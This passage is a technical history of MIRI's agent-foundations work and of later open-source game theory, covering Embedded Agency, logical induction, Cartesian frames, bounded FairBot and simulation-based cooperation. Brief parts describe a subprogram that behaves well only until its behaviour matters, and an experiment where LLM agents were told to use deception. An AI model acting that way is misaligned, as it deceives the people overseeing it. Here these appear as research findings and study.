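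Demski left out the proof for LIDT, and some readers were not convinced. In the comments, Demski argued that an uncertain agent will become certain of a conclusion if it finds a valid proof of it. One reader answered that an uncertain agent doesn't need a proof to cross, because expecting crossing to be 99% safe would be enough. This seems to break the argument at its second step. Another reader asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. That trader makes no difference if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, but the argument might fail if prices follow proofs more loosely. The claim about logical inductors is therefore less secure than the claims about the simpler agents, for which Demski gives the steps.

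Agents that don't reason logically avoid the trap. A reinforcement learner, which tracks only the rewards from its actions, may learn not to cross the bridge if its early crossings are random. But if it starts out optimistic, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Agents that do reason logically need the chicken rule, or something like random exploration, to protect them from spurious proofs in ordinary problems such as the five-and-ten problem, but in Troll Bridge that protection leads to another bad proof. Demski also considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

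### Running a logical inductor

The logical induction algorithm is computable, like AIXItl, and about as impractical. If it prices only ten sentences in steps of one cent, it has about 10^20 combinations of prices to try, and for each one it may have to check 1,024 ways of labelling the sentences true or false. The budgets require further computation, because the formula that limits a trader's losses also has to allow for every labelling. The computation needed for all three tasks grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

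The list of traders is another obstacle. If it orders programs by length, a trader with a 300-bit program might not join the market until about day 10^90. The proof that the market learns a pattern relies on having an unlimited number of days.

*Logical induction in Python* is a short working implementation written to support a guide for software engineers, and its author put simplicity before efficiency. It finds prices and limits budgets as the logical induction paper describes, but the user has to supply the traders, because going through all possible programs would make even a small test impractical. In one example, the only trader buys up to one share of "Socrates is a man" when the price is below 80 cents, and the program settles on a probability of 0.8. The program outputs a list of probabilities, so testing a decision theory would require adding an agent.

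The package's sample run performs two updates. After the first, it gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0. These beliefs are absurd together, but the criterion allows them because a market can behave badly for a finite number of days and still be a logical inductor. For the same reason, no run of any length could show whether a market meets the criterion. The Haskell program for modal agents could expose a mistake in a proof because it gave exact answers. With logical induction, a programmer can watch the parts of the algorithm work but still has to check the theorems by hand.

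## Embedded Agency and the change in MIRI's work, 2017–2026

Logical induction dealt with one item on MIRI's research agenda and left most of the others open. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, took over from Nate Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make in each area of research. His five categories are listed in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Later that year he and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski presented four of them as a single subject in *Embedded Agency*, which appeared first as a series of drawings with text and then as a paper. It is an informal survey of things they did not understand, with a few formulas and some lines of pseudocode but no proposed algorithm.

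### Alexei, Emmy and four problems

Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter herself. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally good theory of agents like Emmy. They divided what was missing into four overlapping problems.

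**Decision theory** is about how Emmy can choose when her choice is itself part of the world. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses only 25 cents.

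An agent that considers only the card in its hand will show a low one. An agent using updateless decision theory keeps the card hidden, because it follows the policy that looked best before the deal. Demski and Garrabrant see a serious difficulty with this solution, because the earlier self has to foresee every situation that could arise, and an agent much smaller than its world can't do that.

**Embedded world-models** are about how such an agent can have beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and crosses out those that conflict with the evidence. Emmy can't store even one complete description. If the truth is missing from the list, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Her beliefs can also change the thing they are about. If you are mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at your map and then build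 something else, no map you draw will be right.

**Robust delegation** is about handing a goal to a more capable successor, which may be a later version of yourself. Much of this part concerns Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what you want once you select hard for it. Choosing basketball players only by height will probably give you a slightly worse team than you hoped for, while carrying an umbrella to make it rain won't work at all.

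One partial remedy is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Suppose you know a range of fairly safe actions, and your scores for them are wrong by c on average. If you pick at random from the best-scoring fraction f, you will overestimate your choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of $1 and the top 1% of actions, the limit is $100. But if a quantilizer rewrites itself, nothing ensures that it will still be a quantilizer afterward.

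**Subsystem alignment** is about parts of an agent that work against the whole. An agent that solves problems by searching through many programs may find one that has its own goals and behaves well only until its behavior matters. In Demski and Garrabrant's simplified case, you want a program that prints only 1s, but you can't understand its code, so you watch it run. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a long time and then a 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so watching can't show in any practical amount of time that a program will never print a 0.

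### Which toy results survived

Several of the earlier results reappear in *Embedded Agency*, though not always with the same job.

| Earlier work | Where it reappears | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten problem | Decision theory | Shows how self-knowledge can ruin an easy choice |
| Reflective oracles | Embedded world-models | Let agents reason about one another without contradiction |
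| Logical induction | Embedded world-models | Gives a partial account of uncertainty about mathematics |
| Löbian obstacle and procrastination paradox | Robust delegation | Mark two opposite ways for trust in a successor to fail |
| Modal agents | Nowhere | |
| Botworld | Nowhere | |

"Embedded Agency" covers the five-and-ten problem in the most detail. In this version the agent takes $10 unless it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, and with a long enough search it again finds a spurious one. Searching for short proofs first helps in the simplest case, because the correct proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant then replace the world program with a much more complicated one that does the same thing. The correct proof now has to work through the complications, but the spurious proof can skip them, so the agent finds it first.

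They also doubt that random exploration is a full answer. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single theft that nobody could have predicted might pay well, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a settled policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft from its own random experiments would wrongly conclude that such a policy is profitable.

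None of this looks hard from outside, because anyone who writes down a decision problem has already specified a place in the world where different agents can be inserted. Demski and Garrabrant call that most of the work. By this standard, much of the problem was already solved for Kumar and Fallenstein's robot in formal Botworld, since its designers had specified its place in advance.

"Embedded Agency" includes the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself, but omits FairBot, PrudentBot and model polymorphism, the device that lets a self-modifying agent keep the same theory. A survey of open problems has less need to cover results that already worked, so the omissions are not a judgment against them. The piece opens with the contrast between AIXI and an agent that the world can take apart, which Botworld had illustrated with Omega and its $100, but it no longer needs a game to explain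 it.

Demski and Garrabrant defended this way of working with an imaginary argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the point is to understand something that will also matter in models people can run. Demski and Garrabrant sided with the theorist and wrote that the answers they wanted "don't need to run". They conceded that a model can be so far from practice that it misses the phenomenon, and gave AIXI as an example.

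Demski and Garrabrant presented the four problems as an "intellectual puzzle" and left aside the longer argument about whether AI developers need the answers. They did not expect future systems to be written in formal logic, or to cause disasters by being bad at counterfactuals. They worried that people would build powerful systems while using confused ideas about what an agent is. That worry is reasonable, but progress on it is harder to judge than a robot's performance in a simulated world, because people can disagree for years about whether they have become less confused.

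### Two formalisms with nothing to run

Garrabrant then posted a mathematical series on Cartesian frames in 2020, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild turned into a paper, *Cartesian Frames* (2021). A Cartesian frame treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe the same situation.

Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set of outcomes W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome in W to each pair. It is a table. Here is one for a stripped-down version of Botworld's Stag Hunt, with Robot 1 as the agent:

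| | Robot 2 attacks | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 attacks** | The stag falls | Robot 1 wastes its attack |
| **Robot 1 waits** | Robot 2 wastes its attack | Nothing happens |

An agent can ensure something if it holds in every cell of at least one row. Robot 1 can ensure that the stag survives, by waiting, but it can't ensure that the stag falls. Treating the two robots as a single agent changes only the boundary between agent and environment. The same four outcomes then form a table with four rows and one column, and the combined agent can ensure that the stag falls. Robot 1 is a subagent of this combined agent.

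The tables also give exact meanings to "observe" and "control". An agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees it and another rules it out. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option "do the first if the fact holds, and otherwise the second". No agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. If it could, it would have the option "rule the fact out if it holds, and otherwise bring it about", which no outcome can satisfy. *Embedded Agency* had made a similar point in words, that an accurate predictor can't tell you its prediction if you always do the opposite of what it tells you.

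The following year, Garrabrant (2021) turned to time in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. He took inspiration from Judea Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics, but replaced Pearl's diagrams of arrows with a way of splitting up a set.

A finite factored set is a finite set with a list of ways to sort its elements into groups, called factors, where choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one element. For example, a pack of 52 cards can be sorted by suit and by rank, and any choice of one suit and one rank leaves exactly one card. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines the answer. "Is the card red?" has only suit in its history, while "Is the card the queen of hearts?" has both suit and rank. One question comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share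 no factors.

Garrabrant proved that a version of orthogonality that allows for known facts matches statistical independence under every probability distribution on the factored set. This lets one sometimes infer an order in time from numbers alone. Suppose you record two bits, X and Y, and don't know which came first:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 18% | 2% |
| **X = 1** | 8% | 72% |

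The bits are correlated, and an arrow in either direction would fit these numbers. A third question, M, is whether the bits differ. They differ 10% of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so M is independent of X, but it is not independent of Y, since the bits differ 31% of the time when Y is 0 and only 3% when Y is 1.

1. Take the independence of X and M as a sign that their histories share no factor.
2. Anyone who knows Y and M can work out X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or in M's.
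3. By step 1, none of them is in M's. So they are all in Y's, and X comes before Y.

You would get these numbers if someone sent the bit X down a noisy line that flips one bit in ten, and Y was the bit received. Step 1 is the weak point because the theorem is about every distribution, while the data give only one, and the two 10% figures could be a coincidence.

Both formalisms are still toy models in the sense used throughout this history, and a computer could check either table. But neither has time steps, a program to write for Robot 1, or limits on memory or computing time. They also make no progress on the problem of logical counterfactuals. A Cartesian frame lists what would happen under every option, including those the agent won't take, but doesn't explain how an agent could fill in the list from its own source code.

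### The research MIRI kept to itself

By then, MIRI had shifted its main effort to other work. In its 2017 fundraiser, it announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, its name for the older agenda. MIRI later described 2017 as a big transitional year because the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming, so colleagues of Demski and Garrabrant were writing more code than before while the two argued that their own answers didn't need to run as programs.

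Soares (2018) described the new work in general terms in *2018 Update*. The researchers were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, the language of the original Botworld. They hoped to find a new basis for optimization that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. They were also experimenting with alignment problems that they considered deeper than any previously put into a computational environment. The ideas came from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

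Soares gave no technical details. MIRI had decided to keep new results private by default, a decision that MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also mentions. He described the goal as "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Outsiders could not examine the evidence of progress, which he admitted was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

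MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. By its 2018 fundraiser, it had added two. A year later, according to MIRI, most of its work was still not public.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he thought the project had moved too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments. The details remain private, so outsiders can't tell which of his explanations is right.

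This statement was about the research begun in 2017, not agent foundations. In the same post, MIRI listed Cartesian frames among its most interesting public work of the year, along with infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### From research to policy

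In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive, and the public more receptive to warnings, than some of his colleagues had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to the institute's growing doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time.

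Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that it could draw on its experience with agent foundations. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their slow progress was little evidence of how hard the problem is. That objection is fair, but MIRI also based its decision on the time available.

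The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. Demski, by then out of a job for a little over a month, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Garrabrant and the others planned to continue as independent researchers. In a funding proposal with colleagues for work on trust between agents, Demski named the "Embedded Agency comic" as probably the best-known product of those seven years.

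The most recent comments from inside MIRI come from a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, which continued into January 2026. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't quite match MIRI's own account, which puts its engineering-heavy research in 2017–2020, so the employee may have meant a different project. The employee named MIRI's technical governance team and a book for the general public as examples of what donations had funded more recently.

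### Why work on the toy models stopped

The record supports only parts of the story that better tools replaced the toy models and that the people who had made the models then left.

Logical induction replaced proof search for some purposes, such as handling uncertainty about unsettled mathematics, but the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* still involves an agent that looks for proofs. Cartesian frames were meant to succeed the standard model of an agent with fixed channels, and nobody offered them as a substitute for a simulator. If Botworld had a successor, it was probably in the undisclosed software. Fallenstein and Soares, who built Botworld, were also behind that software, and both projects put alignment problems into a computer. But this is a guess from a few general sentences, and the software did not produce the results they hoped for.

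The argument that a tool had done its job is strongest for the original Botworld, which Soares had described from the start as a means of explanation. His 2018 list of MIRI's conceptual progress included robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, model polymorphism and the work on putting higher-order logic inside itself, but not Botworld, which is what one would expect if Botworld had only ever been an illustration. The argument doesn't work for the version in the proof assistant, since Kumar and Fallenstein apparently never finished the agent they had set out to build. It applies only partly to modal agents, because the main theorems were finished but open questions remained, and nobody at MIRI seems to have declared the subject closed.

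Departures explain the least, because they came too late. The last progress report on the formal Botworld dates from January 2017, more than seven years before the agent foundations team left in 2024. By then the team had long been working on other things. In 2017, some researchers, including Soares and Fallenstein, changed projects within MIRI.

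## Program-reading agents after MIRI's first papers, 2016–2026

*Embedded Agency* left out the agents that read each other's code, but other researchers kept studying them in game theory, where the topic is usually called program equilibrium or open-source game theory. In much of this later work, researchers try to do without an assumption made in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2014 paper on FairBot and PrudentBot.

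### Proofs with a length limit

Critch, then at MIRI, replaced FairBot's unlimited proof search with a search for proofs of at most k characters. His paper cites the 2014 paper and uses the same method. It appeared as a draft in 2016 and in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

A limit on proof search seems to rule out cooperation, because FairBot 1 would have to prove that FairBot 2 finds a proof that FairBot 1 finds a proof, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two bounded FairBots would do. About 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

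In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch's theorem, in the simplified form that he and his colleagues used in 2022, says:

If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every large enough k, then it proves p(k) for every large enough k.

Here f(k) is a length limit that grows with k. For the two FairBots, p(k) is "both cooperate" and f(k) is k. If there is a proof that both cooperate in at most k characters, they find it and cooperate, so the condition holds.

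The theorem also requires f to grow fast enough to stay above some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k. This is why the proof fits within the limit. One general proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k only requires inserting the number. A limit of a trillion characters takes 13 digits to write, so as the limit grows, it soon far exceeds the proof's length. Like Löb's original proof, the general proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to its own provability.

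This version also assumes that the time needed to write out and check a proof is proportional to its length. It doesn't specify how large k must be for a given pair of programs. Critch and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest extending Bárász and Herreshoff's Haskell program to report the proof length each agent needs.

The bounded FairBot is still unexploitable, and it cooperates with programs other than copies of itself. Roughly, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. If an opponent is so complicated that FairBot can't find a proof that it will cooperate, FairBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

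### Agents that surprise their designers

By 2022 Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. With Dennis and Russell he used the bounded theorem to work out what several similar agents do. These are their results for large k:

| Agent | Rule | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC (the bounded FairBot) | Defects unless it proves that the opponent will cooperate | Both cooperate |
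| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" | Both defect |

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never defects against a cooperator. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. A short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. A CUPOD limited to proofs of 10 characters cooperates even with DefectBot, because it has no room to prove that DefectBot defects, while one allowed a billion characters finds the proof and defects.

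DIMCID appears to be worse than Critch and colleagues realised. They give it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but their own theorem implies the opposite for large k:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.
2. A few more characters turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because anything follows from a false assumption.
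3. DIMCID is looking for exactly this proof, so it finds it and defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore makes it defect, and by the bounded theorem it does.

This is the same spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem. The argument doesn't depend on any property of CooperateBot, so it works for every opponent. It would also settle one of the paper's ten open problems, the match between DIMCID and the bounded FairBot. Both would defect, because DIMCID defects against every opponent and FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

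Another open problem is the match between the bounded FairBot and CUPOD, in which Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. If both searches are unlimited, the 2014 method of numbered worlds gives this answer. At world 0 everything is provable, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. From world 1 on, FairBot defects because CUPOD did not cooperate at world 0, and CUPOD cooperates because FairBot did not defect there. For bounded agents, someone would have to show that one program's search ends without finding a proof and that the other program can't prove that it will, and the bounded theorem doesn't help with that.

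Critch and colleagues also did not know whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. They thought that existing methods might easily produce one, or that the attempt might require a bounded version of provability logic as a whole. The 2016 theorem therefore showed that a version of FairBot could work with finite computation, but did not show this for all the modal agents of 2014.

In a further extension, an agent can cooperate with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two such agents play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 90%.

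"Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs" also applies the theory to human institutions. It describes two organisations that inspect each other's rules and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. By the same reasoning, organisations that behave like CUPOD could start defecting once they become transparent to each other, so the paper suggests changing such policies before allowing inspection. It presents this as a direction for research and does not test it on real institutions.

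### Payor's lemma

One of the ten open problems asks for a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, without the specially built sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a related result that needs no such sentence. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it as follows:

If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group's cooperation is provable, it happens. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if its trustworthiness is provable, which programmers can ensure by writing each member to look for that proof. The rest takes five steps:

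1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x. The system can prove this too, which gives □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Together with step 2 this gives □x → x, so the group is trustworthy.
4. The system has just proved that the group is trustworthy, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the assumption again, x holds. Everyone cooperates.

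Step 3 ends with □x → x, which is where an argument from Löb's theorem would start. Payor's assumption is stronger than that, but the proof is much shorter. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* applies the lemma to groups of agents and estimates that the proofs are roughly three times as efficient in length and complexity.

Agents with unlimited searches cooperate in the same cases whether they look for a proof of cooperation, x, or a proof of trustworthiness, □x → x, because by Löb's theorem each is provable exactly when the other is. But Payor's argument requires much less of □. It uses only two rules. If the system proves p, it also proves that p is provable, and if p and "if p then q" are both provable, so is q.

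A reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* confirmed this with a short argument about worlds, for the case where x is true exactly when □(□x → x) is. The statement □x is true at a world when x is true at every world accessible from it. Suppose x is false at some world. Then there is a second world, accessible from the first, where □x is true but x is false. Because x is false at the second world, the same reasoning gives a third world, accessible from the second, where x is false. This contradicts □x being true at the second world. The argument works however the worlds are arranged, while Löb's theorem needs something like the chain that begins at world 0.

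The lemma might therefore work for agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem can fail. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues for such a version, though its author vouches only for "some of the core intuitions". In May 2026 the LessWrong wiki page *Payor’s Lemma* still described a probabilistic generalisation as possible, not established.

### Running the opponent

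Even a short proof about an opponent may be out of reach if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) does without proofs and lets programs run each other. To make sure that the simulations end, Oesterheld added a small amount of chance. With a probability of 0.1, the program looks like this:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.1:
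        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

Suppose two copies, A and B, play each other. One time in ten, A cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs B, which cooperates outright one time in ten and otherwise runs a new copy of A, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 10% chance of ending it. The chain has about a 35% chance of going past 10 programs, a 0.5% chance of going past 50, and a 1 in 38,000 chance of going past 100. A's chain has nine simulations on average. The program that ends the chain always cooperates and every program before it copies that move, so A is certain to cooperate. B runs its own chain and cooperates too.

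Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the players meet only once, and the repetition happens inside the simulations. Oesterheld's paper cites Jessica Taylor of MIRI, who had earlier suggested a similar rule for agents with a reflective oracle.

Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time, so with the payoffs used throughout this history it averages 0.9 points instead of 1. DefectBot averages 1.2, still less than the 2 points it could have had by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting against the program never scores more than cooperating as long as the program's probability of cooperating outright is at most one half. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

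Oesterheld argued that simulating an opponent takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. Searching in alphabetical order is indeed hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues answered that their theorem holds for any order of search, so a programmer could put the known proof of mutual cooperation first, and both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. This is correct for two FairBots, but it requires somebody to have the right proof already. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a FairBot with a cleverer search would run on an ordinary computer, and left building one as an open problem.

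Simulation has a practical weakness of its own, because the opponent's code determines how long the simulation takes. Quinn's program exploited this in the 2013 tournament by stalling. Oesterheld's theory sets no time limit and treats a program that never stops as playing some fixed move, such as defecting.

*Robust program equilibrium* cites Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. It addresses the same question as the 2014 paper, how programs can cooperate without being identical, but uses a different method.

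### Whether different designs cooperate with each other

By 2022 there were several robust ways for a program to cooperate with others of its kind. This raised the old problem of cliques again, now between methods, because a program that relies on proofs and one that relies on simulation might defect against each other. In a note that year, Oesterheld used Löb's theorem to show that his simulating program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate.

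1. If p is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if p is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, p is provable, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC's condition for cooperating is easier to meet. CIMCIC only needs to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, which is true of any program that copies its moves.

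PrudentBot is the exception, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance and so fails PrudentBot's test. The original PrudentBot would therefore defect against it. Oesterheld relaxed the test so that PrudentBot accepts a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with a probability at or above a set threshold. If the simulating program cooperates outright 10% of the time, the threshold can be at most 90% for it to pass.

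This note uses the programs and method of the 2014 paper. For simplicity, it mostly ignores limits on proof length, though the simulating program could hardly run an opponent whose proof search never ends.

### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program breaks down if it has to simulate two opponents, because each simulation can start two more and the number can grow without limit. If each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others, the chance that the process ever stops is only one in nine.

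In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) made simulations stop together by giving the programs a shared source of randomness. They also dropped the earlier work's assumption that players have no private information. Their programs can agree to reveal such information if others do the same.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer built the stopping rule into the programs themselves. Each program draws a number T from a random sequence and treats it as the number of imaginary rounds already played. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs for each earlier round, first removing the beginning of the random sequence so that they draw smaller numbers. The simulations can therefore never be more than T deep. The program then responds to the imaginary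 history, for instance by punishing whoever defected first.

The number of simulations still multiplies at every level, but most are duplicates. If the probability of stopping is small and the programs repeat every calculation, their expected running time is infinite, even though they are certain to finish. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected running time finite.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when all players see the same random sequence, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit that player to. This comes close to Tennenholtz's 2004 result, which relied on comparing program texts, but doesn't require the programs to be identical.

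Without shared randomness, some agreements cannot be enforced. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers, and if two do, everybody gets 9. Two pirates who both see the third defect can therefore limit him to 9.

If pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, the other two, running the type of program that Cooper and colleagues designed, can each detect this at most three quarters of the time. Their detections are independent because their random numbers are, so they both hire lawyers in only 9 cases out of 16. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces, more than he would get by cooperating. If the others retaliate by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66. The paper also proves that no program can secure full cooperation in this game if it uses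 its opponents' code only by running it and doesn't rely on trapping a defector in a simulation that never ends.

Cooper and colleagues cite the 2014 paper as one of the earlier routes to robust cooperation, but avoid proofs because some programs are too hard to interpret. The subject is still active. The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026) covered this work and how a simulating program can avoid cooperating with CooperateBot.

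### Language models as players

In all the work so far, a person wrote the programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had language models read and write them.

The researchers first tested whether models can tell what a program will do, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing software library. A model saw a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran each strategy to get the right answer. They repeated the test after hiding the strategies' names, and again after replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string.

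| Model | Original code | Hidden class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The scores barely fell when the names were removed, so the better models were probably following the code and not just recognising famous strategies. They did worse on programs that use chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But even a model that is right 88% of the time can't offer FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, which rests on proof.

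In the second experiment, two agents based on Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each run had 10 stages, and at each stage the programs played 10 rounds. Each program received its opponent's code as input, and between stages each agent could study the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The agents were instructed to maximise their score, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they pick up, but the other player loses two points if the coin was theirs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing 10 times.

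The programs made most use of their opponents' code in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents kept reacting to each other, but mostly between stages, when they rewrote their programs. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no link to the opponent's previous one. The programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they settled on variants of tit for tat, and more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent's program simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move, but it assumed a greedy opponent instead of running the real opponent's code.

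The agents with cooperative instructions lost a few points to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would evolve if successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

FairBot was built for a single-round game, where reading code is the only basis for cooperation. In these games, the programs played 10 rounds at a time and could reward or punish earlier moves, as tit for tat does without reading any code. The drop in code-reading suggests that the agents found responding to earlier moves easier. The experiment therefore shows that language models can play such games competently, but gives little evidence that access to the code made them cooperate.

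Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the 2014 paper as theoretical background. They say that games between programs are attractive partly because the programs could be formally verified, but they do no formal verification themselves and leave open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checked safety proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), from the same month, uses the older method in an appendix, where it derives cooperation between two FairBots from Löb's theorem. The derivation relies on unlimited proof search, a requirement Critch had removed nine years earlier.

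## Did the toy models teach anything that carries over?

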